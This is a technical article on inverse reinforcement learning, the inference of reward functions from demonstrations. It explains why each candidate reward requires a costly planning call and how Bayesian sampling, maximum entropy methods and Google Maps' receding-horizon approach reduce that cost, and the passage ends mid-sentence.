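# The computational cost of testing candidate rewards, and how reward inference reduces it

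## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and the planning problem inside it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent values from a record of its behaviour. The agent, called the expert, may be a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot or a foraging animal. IRL expresses these values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, and assumes that the expert seeks a high total. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a given reward and finds good behaviour. Engineers use IRL when they cannot easily write the reward by hand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics, autonomous driving and navigation in Google Maps among the uses of IRL. Control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s under the name of inverse optimal control.

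IRL takes a lot of computation because testing a candidate reward (a reward function proposed as an explanation of the behaviour) requires knowing how an agent with that reward would act. Working this out is itself a planning or reinforcement learning problem, and a search through many candidates may have to solve it again for each one.

### A corridor of three cells

Most work on IRL describes the expert's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

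A three-cell gridworld illustrates these parts. The cells form a corridor and are numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. Every step that begins in cell 3 earns a reward of 1, and all other steps earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 as much if it arrives one step later, and 0.81 as much if it arrives two steps later.

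The action value, or Q-value, written Q\*(s, a), is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the action values together:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state. In the corridor the solution is:

| Cell | Action | Next cell | Reward now | Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
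| 1 | left | 1 | 0 | 7.29 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 0 | 8.10 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0 | 7.29 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 1 | 9.10 |
| 3 | right | 3 | 1 | 10.00 |

An agent that stays in cell 3 for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it instead steps left once and then returns to stay, it collects 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

Q\* appears on both sides of the equation, so filling in the table takes some work. Value iteration, the textbook method, starts with zeros everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by 0.9, and even this corridor needs 66 sweeps before every entry is within 0.01 of its true value. A planning call is one such computation of the best policy, or of its action values, under one candidate reward. Without a usable model of the environment, the policy or values have to be learned by trial and error, using reinforcement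 learning.

### Running the problem backwards

An observer who doesn't know the reward sees someone walk right from cell 1 to cell 3 and then keep pressing against the end wall. The observer has to infer which rewards would explain this behaviour.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for this question in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began with the easy case, in which the observer knows the expert's whole policy, and characterised every reward under which that policy is optimal. If the reward depends on the state alone and the expert always takes action a₁, the condition for every other action a is

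$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0$$

where P holds the transition probabilities for an action. The inverse matrix turns rewards into the long-run values of the expert's policy, and the bracket before it compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. For the corridor, with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the three cells, the condition boils down to two inequalities: r₂ ≤ r₃ and r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃. The true reward (0, 0, 1) satisfies them. So do (0, 1, 1), (5, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 0).

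Ng and Russell called this surplus of answers degeneracy. To choose among the rewards, they used a heuristic that favours those separating the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This gave a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently because the expert has already supplied the optimal policy, which would otherwise have to be computed. In real data, however, a demonstration (a recorded sequence of states and actions) covers only some of the states, and people make mistakes.

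### Two models of an imperfect expert

To allow for mistakes, an IRL method needs a behaviour model, an assumed link from a reward to the probability of each piece of behaviour. One standard choice is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}}$$

The subscript R shows that each reward has its own table of action values. The coefficient β sets how reliable the expert is. When β is zero, the expert picks actions at random, and as β grows, its choices become closer to optimal. With β = 1, an expert in cell 2 of the corridor steps right with probability 0.85, because the two action values there differ by 1.71.

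The other standard choice puts the probability on whole paths. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the distribution over paths that matches the expert's average features (miles of motorway, number of left turns) and commits itself to nothing further. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the most spread-out one that meets the requirement is, when moves have certain outcomes,

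$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where f counts the features along path ζ, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) adds up the numerator over every possible path.

The maximum entropy and Boltzmann models can assign different probabilities to routes with equal rewards. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each. On 7,403 held-out taxi trips in Pittsburgh, the maximum entropy model's likeliest route matched 78.8% of the distance driven on average, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann model. The gain is modest, and Boltzmann choice remains the usual assumption in Bayesian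 work.

Ziebart later developed maximum causal entropy IRL for environments in which actions have uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of the problem. The method replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth average that gives better actions more weight, but it still requires solving the equation for each candidate reward.

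### Where the planning call enters

Since many rewards fit, it makes sense to keep a probability for each. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Bayes' theorem. With P(R) as the prior, the probability of a reward before anyone sees the demonstrations D, the posterior is

$$P(R \mid D) \ \propto\ P(R) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}}$$

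Most of this takes very little computation. The prior is a formula, and the product runs over the recorded steps. The normalising constant is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Computing Q\* takes much more, because evaluating even one factor of the product requires first solving the Bellman equation for that particular R.

Suppose the reward class, the set of candidates under consideration, has three members: a reward at cell 3, a reward at cell 1, or no reward anywhere. The demonstration is one step right from each cell, and β = 1. If the reward is at cell 3, the likelihood is 0.69 × 0.85 × 0.71, or about 0.42. If it is at cell 1, the likelihood is about 0.014. If there is no reward, each step has probability 0.5 and the likelihood is 0.125. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 75%, 2% and 23%, respectively. A general-purpose program would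 make three planning calls to compute them.

Realistic reward classes are continuous, so their members can't be listed. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Every proposed move requires computing the action values of a new candidate, which they called "an expensive operation". An outer loop changes the candidate reward, and an inner loop does the planning. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the basic method may run the inner loop thousands of times. Maximum entropy IRL has the same structure. Each adjustment of the weights θ needs a backward pass through the states to compute Z, then a forward pass to find how often the modelled agent visits each state. Ziebart and colleagues,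 whose road network had more than 300,000 states, saved time by adding up only a fixed set of reasonably good paths.

Comparisons are a different kind of evidence. Show a person two finished trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison, gives the probability of the answer as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid R) = \frac{e^{G_R(\tau_1)}}{e^{G_R(\tau_1)} + e^{G_R(\tau_2)}}$$

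where G is just the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. In the corridor, let one trajectory begin its three steps in cells 1, 2 and 3, and the other in cells 1, 2 and 1. If cell 3 pays, the totals are 1 and 0, and the person prefers the first trajectory with probability 0.73. If cell 1 pays, the totals are 1 and 2, and the probability drops to 0.27. Testing a candidate takes a few additions. The formula contains no action values and no transition function.

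The Bradley-Terry formula looks much like the maximum entropy one, but it takes less computation because its denominator covers only the two options being compared. The maximum entropy denominator covers everything the expert could have done, which for a 20-step walk in the corridor is already 1,048,576 possibilities. Planning is the efficient way to take them all into account. Someone who learns a reward from comparisons will usually still want a policy that does well by it, but can wait to compute one until the search over rewards is over.

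### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Under Boltzmann choice, behaviour depends only on the differences between action values within a state, so a change to the reward that preserves those differences cannot be detected from the data.

Adding a constant is the plainest case. Give the corridor agent 2 extra on every step and each action value rises by 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. In cell 2 the values become 29 and 27.29, and the gap is still 1.71. (This relies on the task never ending. If the walk stopped at cell 3, a bonus for every step would pay the agent to dawdle.)

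Potential-based shaping is more general. Ng and colleagues introduced it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ of the state and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Every action value in state s then falls by the same amount, Φ(s). In the corridor, let Φ be the best value attainable from each cell: 8.1, 9 and 10. Stepping right from cell 2 now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and stepping left earns 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The same calculation in the other cells gives 0 for every step right and a penalty for every step left. The original reward described somebody who likes cell 3, whereas the new one describes somebody who has no interest in cell 3 and hates stepping left. Boltzmann-rational behaviour in this corridor is the same under both rewards, so no number of demonstrations there can show which one is correct.

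The all-zero reward makes every action value 0, so every policy is optimal, and a behaviour model that demands only optimality lets it explain any behaviour. Under Boltzmann choice, however, it predicts that each action is taken with probability 1/2. After ten repetitions of the three-step demonstration, the reward in cell 3 is about 170,000 times as likely as no reward, since (0.417 / 0.125)¹⁰ ≈ 170,000. More data can therefore rule out the zero reward, but more data of the same kind will not remove the ambiguity caused by shaping.

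A theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows exactly how much a Boltzmann-rational expert's policy reveals about the reward. It determines the reward up to potential shaping and moving reward among the possible next states while keeping its expected value for each state and action. The theorem assumes that β is known. If β is unknown, the reward's scale cannot be determined either, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a matching result for entropy-regularised experts from finite state spaces to very general ones.

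Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this ambiguity does no harm under the standard behaviour models so long as the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned. They found no such guarantee for a new environment. For example, if the corridor's controls are swapped so that the "right" button moves the agent left, an agent that likes cell 3 will start pressing "left", but an agent with a stored penalty for pressing "left" will keep pressing "right" and finish in cell 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how demonstrations of one reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, narrow the set of possible rewards.

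Ambiguity also wastes computation. When two candidate rewards differ only by shaping, the demonstrations don't change their relative odds from the prior. A search that tests both makes two planning calls, and the second adds no information about how well either fits the demonstrations.

### Three meanings of "sample-efficient"

"Sample-efficient" can mean that a reward-inference method tests few candidate rewards, takes few steps in the environment, or uses few answers from people.

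Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for N states, a uniform prior and suitably small rewards, their random walk over candidate rewards needs on the order of N² log(1/ε) moves to come within an error ε of the posterior. This limits the number of candidates the walk visits, but does not include the computation needed to plan for each one.

The number of environment steps matters when a planning call involves reinforcement learning on a physical robot or a slow simulator. The 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues can work in the strictly batch setting, with recorded trajectories and no access to the environment, so it can use hours of computation without taking any new steps.

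People's answers include both demonstrations and comparisons. In the 2026 work, Bajgar and colleagues use the posterior to choose the starting state of the next demonstration, so that it reduces uncertainty or improves the resulting policy as much as possible. This saves the expert's time but requires more computation, because the program must update the posterior after each demonstration before it can choose the next starting state.

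## Estimating what a search over rewards will cost

A rough estimate made before a search starts can show whether it will take minutes or years. The total cost is

$$C_{\text{total}} = K \times C_{\text{plan}} + C_{\text{data}}$$

where K is the number of candidate rewards the search tests, C_plan is the cost of one planning call and C_data is the cost of collecting the demonstrations. The same demonstrations serve for every candidate, so their cost enters only once. Planning dominates the time of each iteration, as Arora and Doshi note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), so the formula leaves out the small cost of scoring each candidate.

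### One planning call

With S states and A actions, one sweep of value iteration takes S²A multiplications if any state can follow any other. If each action leads to at most b states and the program skips the zeros, a sweep takes at most SAb multiplications.

Reducing the error by a factor of F takes about ln F / ln(1/γ) sweeps. A thousandfold reduction took 66 sweeps in the corridor at γ = 0.9, and it takes 135 at 0.95, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999. The number of sweeps needed to reach a fixed accuracy grows slightly faster as γ approaches 1, because the values also get larger. Feinberg and He (2020) proved a bound for this case in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*. If the best immediate rewards in different states differ by at most 1, their bound implies that finding a policy within 0.01 of optimal takes at most 149 sweeps at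 γ = 0.95 and 11,508 at 0.999.

The inference needs more accurate action values when there is more data. Under Boltzmann choice, an error of up to δ in the action values can shift the log-probability of each recorded step by up to 2βδ. With β = 1, δ = 0.01 and 50 steps, the total shift could reach 1, which would change the likelihood by a factor of 2.7. The real shift is usually smaller, because much of the error is the same for every action in a state and cancels. Reducing the error also takes fairly little computation. At γ = 0.95, reducing it by another factor of ten takes 45 more sweeps.

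Finding the exact optimal policy can take much longer. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) showed that the number of sweeps can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The extra sweeps are needed to separate actions whose values are nearly equal. Boltzmann choice gives such actions nearly equal probabilities, so reward inference can stop before separating them.

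Policy iteration is the main alternative. It starts from some policy, computes that policy's values exactly by solving S linear equations, switches every state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats until no action changes. Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes about S³/3 multiplications, and choosing the new actions takes another S²A.

The number of rounds is harder to predict. Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, proved an upper limit that equals 25,920 rounds for 144 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, but noted that policy iteration needs very few in practice. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, constructed problems with at most two actions per state on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states,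 N. Their construction sets γ within 4⁻ᴺ of 1, and Scherrer's limit still holds at any fixed discount, so the result matters little for estimates at γ = 0.95 or 0.99.

Recent timings show how much planning time depends on the structure of the problem. *A Globally Convergent Line-Search Quasi-Newton Method for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Mo and Yu, 2026) compares ten solvers on four families of problems. Its quasi-Newton method builds an approximate inverse of the matrix in the policy-iteration equations and carries it over from one iteration to the next. The table gives seconds per planning call on an Apple M2 processor, for 4,096 states and 4 actions.

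| Problem | Value iteration, γ = 0.99 / 0.999 | Policy iteration, γ = 0.99 / 0.999 | Quasi-Newton, γ = 0.99 / 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue (length changes by at most 1) | 0.37 / 3.68 | 0.018 / 0.015 | 0.81 / 27.0 |
| Six loosely linked clusters | 21.4 / over 60 | 4.03 / 3.73 | 0.32 / 0.41 |
| Random, 8 next states per action | 0.45 / 4.38 | 13.3 / 13.3 | 0.010 / 0.012 |
| Dense, any state can follow any other | 21.7 / over 60 | 2.52 / 2.92 | 0.14 / 0.11 |

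Value iteration takes about ten times as long at the higher of the two discounts, as the sweep formula predicts, while policy iteration's running time hardly changes. Policy iteration is fastest on the queue, whose equations are easy to solve directly, and slowest by far on the random problem at γ = 0.99. An accelerated form of value iteration had the best average rank over all 32 test problems, narrowly ahead of the quasi-Newton method. The choice of solver can greatly change how long a search takes. Testing 10,000 candidates on the clustered problem at γ = 0.99 would take about 60 hours with value iteration and 54 minutes with the quasi-Newton method.

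### Two worked estimates

In a 12 × 12 gridworld with 144 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, a dense sweep takes 144² × 4 = 82,944 multiplications, and 135 sweeps take about 11 million. Policy iteration takes about 1.1 million per round, so ten rounds would take about as many. At a billion multiplications per second, testing one candidate reward takes about 11 milliseconds.

A million candidates would then take about three hours. A million samples is realistic for a random walk, since Bajgar and colleagues drew that many with Ramachandran and Amir's method on a grid of only nine states. If transitions are sparse, with each action leading to at most four cells, a sweep takes 2,304 multiplications and the million candidates take about five minutes.

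Adding a variable to the state has the opposite effect. If the agent also carries a fuel gauge with 12 levels, there are 1,728 states, each dense sweep takes 144 times as long, and the three hours become nearly 19 days. Arora and Doshi point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that discretising a continuous space causes the same growth.

Now suppose the environment is a simulator and each planning call is a ten-minute reinforcement learning run. A million calls would take 19 years on one machine, so it makes more sense to start from the time available. A week allows 1,008 runs. Results also vary somewhat with the random seed, and if each candidate needs three runs to average this out, the week covers only 336 candidates.

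### How the number of candidates grows

Grid search tries every combination of a fixed set of values. With ten values per parameter, a reward with d parameters needs 10ᵈ planning calls. At 11 milliseconds each, three parameters take 11 seconds, six take three hours and ten take three and a half years. With the ten-minute simulator, three parameters already take a week. Giving each cell of the 12 × 12 grid its own reward would require 10¹⁴⁴ calls. The calls are independent, so a hundred machines can finish a grid search almost a hundred times faster.

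Gradient methods avoid this exponential growth. In maximum entropy IRL, each planning call gives the slope of the likelihood in every parameter, so 200 steps take about 200 calls whether there are 3 parameters or 30. If the program instead has to estimate the slope by changing one parameter at a time, each step with 30 parameters takes 31 calls, and 200 steps take 6,200. The number of steps depends on the shape of the likelihood and can be much higher than 200. The search returns a single reward, so it does not show how many others fit equally well.

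Random-walk sampling does show the alternatives. *Explicit convergence bounds for Metropolis Markov chains* (Andrieu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studies a standard sampler on smooth distributions with one well-behaved peak. With a suitable step size, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d. The paper's upper bound also grows with the ratio of the distribution's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. This ratio can be large for rewards because demonstrations give no information about potential shaping. So more demonstrations narrow the posterior in some directions and leave it as wide as the prior in others, and a random walk explores such a long, thin ridge slowly.

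Reducing d also reduces the computation. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the search takes so much computation because one complex reward has to explain all the demonstrations. They propose dividing the observations into groups that much simpler rewards can explain.

### PolicyWalk, step by step

Ramachandran and Amir's random walk, PolicyWalk, saves computation by keeping the best policy for the current reward and replanning only when a new reward makes that policy suboptimal. Each reward is a list of numbers, one per state, on a grid with spacing δ.

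1. Choose a random starting reward R and find its best policy π by policy iteration.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward R̃ on the grid, for example by raising or lowering one state's reward by δ.
3. Compute the action values of the old policy π under the new reward R̃.
4. If some action now beats the one that π recommends, run policy iteration again, starting from π. Otherwise π is still optimal and its action values are the ones the likelihood needs.
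5. Move to R̃ with probability equal to the ratio of its posterior probability to that of R, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 is cheap because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the reward:

$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$$

The inverse matrix depends only on the policy, so the program can store it until the policy changes.

For example, suppose the current reward in the three-cell corridor is (0, 0, 1), the best policy is "always step right", and δ = 0.25. The walk proposes (0.25, 0, 1). Under the old policy, the value of cell 1 rises from 8.10 to 8.35 and the other two values stay the same. Stepping right is still best everywhere, so no planning is necessary. The likelihood of the earlier three-step demonstration falls from 0.417 to 0.372, so with a uniform prior, the walk accepts the move with probability 0.89. The reward in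 cell 1 can then rise to 0.5 and 0.75 without replanning. At 1, staying in cell 1 is better than walking to cell 3, so the program has to run policy iteration again.

On the 144-state grid, once the state values are known, recomputing all the action values in step 3 takes 82,944 multiplications, the same as one sweep. If one proposal in ten changes the policy and two rounds of policy iteration repair it, the average proposal takes about 0.3 million multiplications, compared with 11 million for value iteration from scratch. A million proposals would then take five minutes instead of three hours. Repairs can be even faster when only one state's action changes, since Scherrer notes that updating the values then takes on the order of S² operations instead of S³. The program does any needed repair even for proposals it then rejects, so a computing budget should include those too.

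Ramachandran and Amir's guarantee on the length of the walk is less useful for estimating computation than it looks. It requires the largest allowed reward, R_max, to shrink in proportion to 1/N for N states. With β fixed, smaller rewards make the modelled expert less reliable, which changes the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but this does not undo the change. If R_max and β both stay at 1, the bound contains a factor of e^(4N/(1 − γ)), and the exponent is 11,520 for the 144-state grid. The theorem therefore does not show that the walk will converge quickly, though it may.

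### Correlated samples

Successive rewards in the walk are nearly identical, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand independent draws from the posterior. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho_k$$

Here n is the number of steps and ρ_k is the correlation between values k steps apart. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.999 and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, then τ is 1,999, and a million steps are equivalent to about 500 independent draws.

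This gives a way to estimate K for a sampler. The error in a posterior mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of n_eff, so reducing the error to 5% of the standard deviation takes 400 effective draws. With τ = 1,999, that requires about 800,000 proposals.

Andrieu and colleagues analysed a sampler that moves all d parameters at once, with a step size tied in a standard way to the distribution's sharpest curvature. In that setting, τ for a single parameter's mean is at least 2d, so with 144 parameters each effective draw would take at least 288 steps. This is only a rough guide for PolicyWalk, because its proposals typically change one parameter at a time. On a 144-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues measured 246 seconds per effective draw for PolicyWalk and less than one second for their own method.

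The walk rejects most jumps when the step size δ is large, and successive samples are highly correlated when it is small. In PolicyWalk, small jumps also change the policy less often, so they take less computation. The best δ therefore gives the most effective draws per second, even if another δ gives more per step.

A short pilot run can estimate τ, but the estimate will be too low if the run never leaves the first region of the posterior it explores. Running several chains from different starting points helps to reveal this. A common check, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1. For Bajgar and colleagues' gradient-based samplers, R̂ was 1.01 or less for every reward parameter.

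### What to measure first

Planning time can vary between candidate rewards, so timing a few dozen planner calls on rewards drawn from the prior gives a better estimate than timing one.

| Setting | What dominates the cost | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Known model, a few hundred states, up to five reward parameters | Nothing; a grid search takes minutes | Time per planning call |
| Known model, a separate reward for every state | Number of candidates | τ, from several pilot chains |
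| Thousands of states, or γ above 0.99 | Planning call | Time per call with two or three solvers |
| Simulator with reinforcement learning inside | Planning call | Training time, and variation between seeds |
| Reinforcement learning on a physical robot | Environment steps in each planning call | Robot hours per training run |
| Few expert hours, cheap planning | Demonstrations | Expert time per demonstration, and how many states each one covers |

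## Making each planning call cheaper

One way to reduce K × C_plan is to do less work in each planning call without changing the search. The techniques depend on whether the program has a complete map of the environment or only a simulator in which to try actions.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used a complete map and trips that people made with Google Maps navigation to infer what drivers care about. They describe their work as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn onto the next segment, and the network has about 200 million states. Every segment has a reward of zero or less, so the reward acts as a penalty, and the trip ends at the destination. They trained on 110 million routes and validated on another 10 million.

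Whether a turn is good depends on where the driver is going, so each destination needs its own plan. Testing one candidate reward on a batch of eight trips can therefore take eight planning calls. Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years on a cluster of V100 graphics processors, or about 0.4 seconds of GPU time per route.

Barnes and colleagues rejected a shortcut like Ziebart and colleagues' fixed set of paths because the Maps service returns only about five candidate routes per trip, and these often don't include the route the driver took.

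### Random turns nearby, best route beyond

For every segment s, maximum entropy IRL needs the value

$$v(s) = \log \sum_{\tau:\, s \to \text{destination}} e^{r(\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all paths τ from s to the destination and r(τ) is the total reward along a path. The program computes these values by sweeping backwards from the destination, and each sweep carries information back by one segment. The average driving trip in the data has about 100 segments, so about 100 sweeps pass before the start of such a trip has any value at all. Finding only the best route takes much less work. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, works outwards from the destination and settles each segment once.

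Barnes and colleagues combined the two computations in Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). It models a driver who chooses somewhat randomly for the next H turns and then follows the best route. For each recorded trip, RHIP does the following:

1. Run Dijkstra's algorithm from the destination to find the reward of the best route from every segment.
2. Starting from these values, make H sweeps of the maximum entropy update, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s′) and v(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).
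3. Give each turn a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a).
4. From each segment of the recorded trip, project two continuations. One begins with the turn that the driver took, and the other with a turn that the model chooses. Both continue with random turns up to the horizon and the best route after it.
5. Change the reward parameters to favour the segments in the continuation that begins with the driver's turn over those in the model's.

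Several older methods are special cases of RHIP. With H = 0, RHIP becomes maximum margin planning, a 2006 method that compares the driver's route only with the best route. With H = 1, it uses Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann model, in which the driver judges each turn by its best continuation. With unlimited H, it becomes maximum entropy IRL.

In the earlier example of three equally good routes, suppose the stretch shared by two of them is one segment long. With H = 1, the model accounts for only the first fork and assigns the separate route a probability of 50%. With H = 2, it also accounts for the second fork and assigns each route a probability of one third.

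In the experiments, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. It was faster because one run of Dijkstra's algorithm replaced most of the sweeps. Its accuracy is more surprising, since the calculation is cruder. Barnes and colleagues suggest that it may describe drivers better, since they perhaps weigh many nearby alternatives and approximate the rest of the trip. However, the evidence for higher accuracy is weak. With the richest reward, RHIP matched 50.30% of driving routes exactly and maximum entropy matched 50.07% (p = 0.051).

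A finite horizon also prevents the sum of path weights in maximum entropy planning from becoming infinite. Suppose every segment leads to two others and has reward r. There are 2ⁿ paths of n segments, each with weight eⁿʳ, so the sum over all lengths is finite only if 2eʳ is less than 1, which requires r below about −0.69. At r = −1 the sweeps converge, but at r = −0.5 the number of paths grows faster with length than their weights shrink, so the sum is infinite. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition and saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero. They controlled the problem by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

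### A better starting point and a smaller graph

The sweeps for the full maximum entropy model can also start closer to the answer. The usual starting value is minus infinity everywhere except at the destination. Barnes and colleagues instead start from the best-route values that Dijkstra's algorithm provides. If two routes lead to the destination, with rewards −1 and −2, the best-route value is −1, which is close to the correct value of log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = −0.69. This made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

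Compressing the road graph saved more computation. The program stores the exits from all segments in a table whose rows have equal width, so a few complicated junctions widen every row and leave many entries empty. Splitting these junctions into several simpler ones reduced the average width in the test regions from 4.9 to 3.0. Merging each segment that has only one exit with the segment after it reduced the average number of states from about 124,000 to 84,000. Together the two changes made training 2.7 times as fast, mostly because of the merging, and accuracy stayed at about 45%. Merging is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a neural network, because the program adds up the features of the merged segments.

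Some standard improvements did not help. The forward pass computes how often the modelled driver uses each segment, and a direct solver made it faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes but not on larger ones. A more compact format, which stores only the exits that exist, ran 50 times slower than the padded table. A faster eigenvalue solver for the backward pass was numerically unstable, because values far from the destination are tiny and the policy depends on their ratios.

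### Planner and reward class compared

Barnes and colleagues also varied the reward class. The linear reward has 3,900 parameters worldwide and the neural network has 144,000. A third class gives every road edge its own parameter, 360 million in all, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. The table shows the percentage of driving trips in nine metropolitan areas for which the best route under the learned reward matched the driver's route exactly.

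| Planner | Linear | Network | One parameter per edge | Network plus edge parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route only (H = 0) | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Boltzmann choice (H = 1) | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP, best horizon tested | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The fastest route alone matched 40.3% of trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7%.

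With the best planner, moving from the linear reward to the richest one adds 4.8 percentage points of accuracy. With the linear reward, changing the planner adds up to 3.1 points, 2.8 of which come from allowing a single random turn. The three planners with random turns differ by at most 0.9 points for any reward class. In this study, therefore, using a probabilistic planner that needs little compute reduced accuracy less than using a simple reward class.

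Part of the gain from edge parameters comes from correcting map errors rather than learning drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive correction for that segment. In Spokane, the model learned a large penalty for a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These corrections improve the routes, but they would mislead anyone who interpreted the edge parameters as drivers' preferences. They also cannot transfer to roads outside the training data.

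Accuracy and likelihood can also give different rankings. With RHIP, edge parameters alone matched more driving routes than the linear reward, but their negative log-likelihood was much worse (26.7 against 3.9; lower is better). Adding the network improved it to 2.9. Ranking candidates by likelihood, as Bayesian IRL does, would therefore have put edge parameters alone below the linear reward.

Worldwide, the final model raised the rate of exact matches for driving from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The relative gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers, measured only in the nine metropolitan areas, was about 24%.

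### Short plans in a simulator

A simulator returns the next state for a chosen action, but it provides no list of states to sweep over and no graph for Dijkstra's algorithm to search. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) keeps the limited horizon and replaces the sweeps with samples. At each step of a simulated episode, the method draws many random sequences of K controls around the current plan, simulates each one, and gives low-cost sequences exponentially more weight. It then adjusts the cost function so that the weighted sequences resemble the next K steps of the demonstrations, carries out the first control of the plan, and repeats.

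The work per step depends on K and the number of samples, so high-dimensional states pose less of a problem. Xu and colleagues prove that if the mismatch in each short plan is below ε, the distribution of visited states differs from the expert's by less than T√(ε/2) over a task of T steps. However, the method does not guarantee a globally optimal plan. A plan of K simulated steps includes nothing beyond step K, so the learned cost has to provide guidance along the way. RHIP instead uses Dijkstra's algorithm to account for the value of a distant destination.

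### Updating the reward before the policy is ready

Some recent methods still solve a full reinforcement learning problem before every reward update. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one reinforcement learning run per gradient step for each distinct set of environment dynamics in its data. With 50 gradient steps and four sets of dynamics, a single round of reward estimation would take 200 runs.

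Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, replaced the two loops with one. They look for the reward parameters θ under which the optimal entropy-regularised policy π_θ gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. The slope of the log-likelihood is

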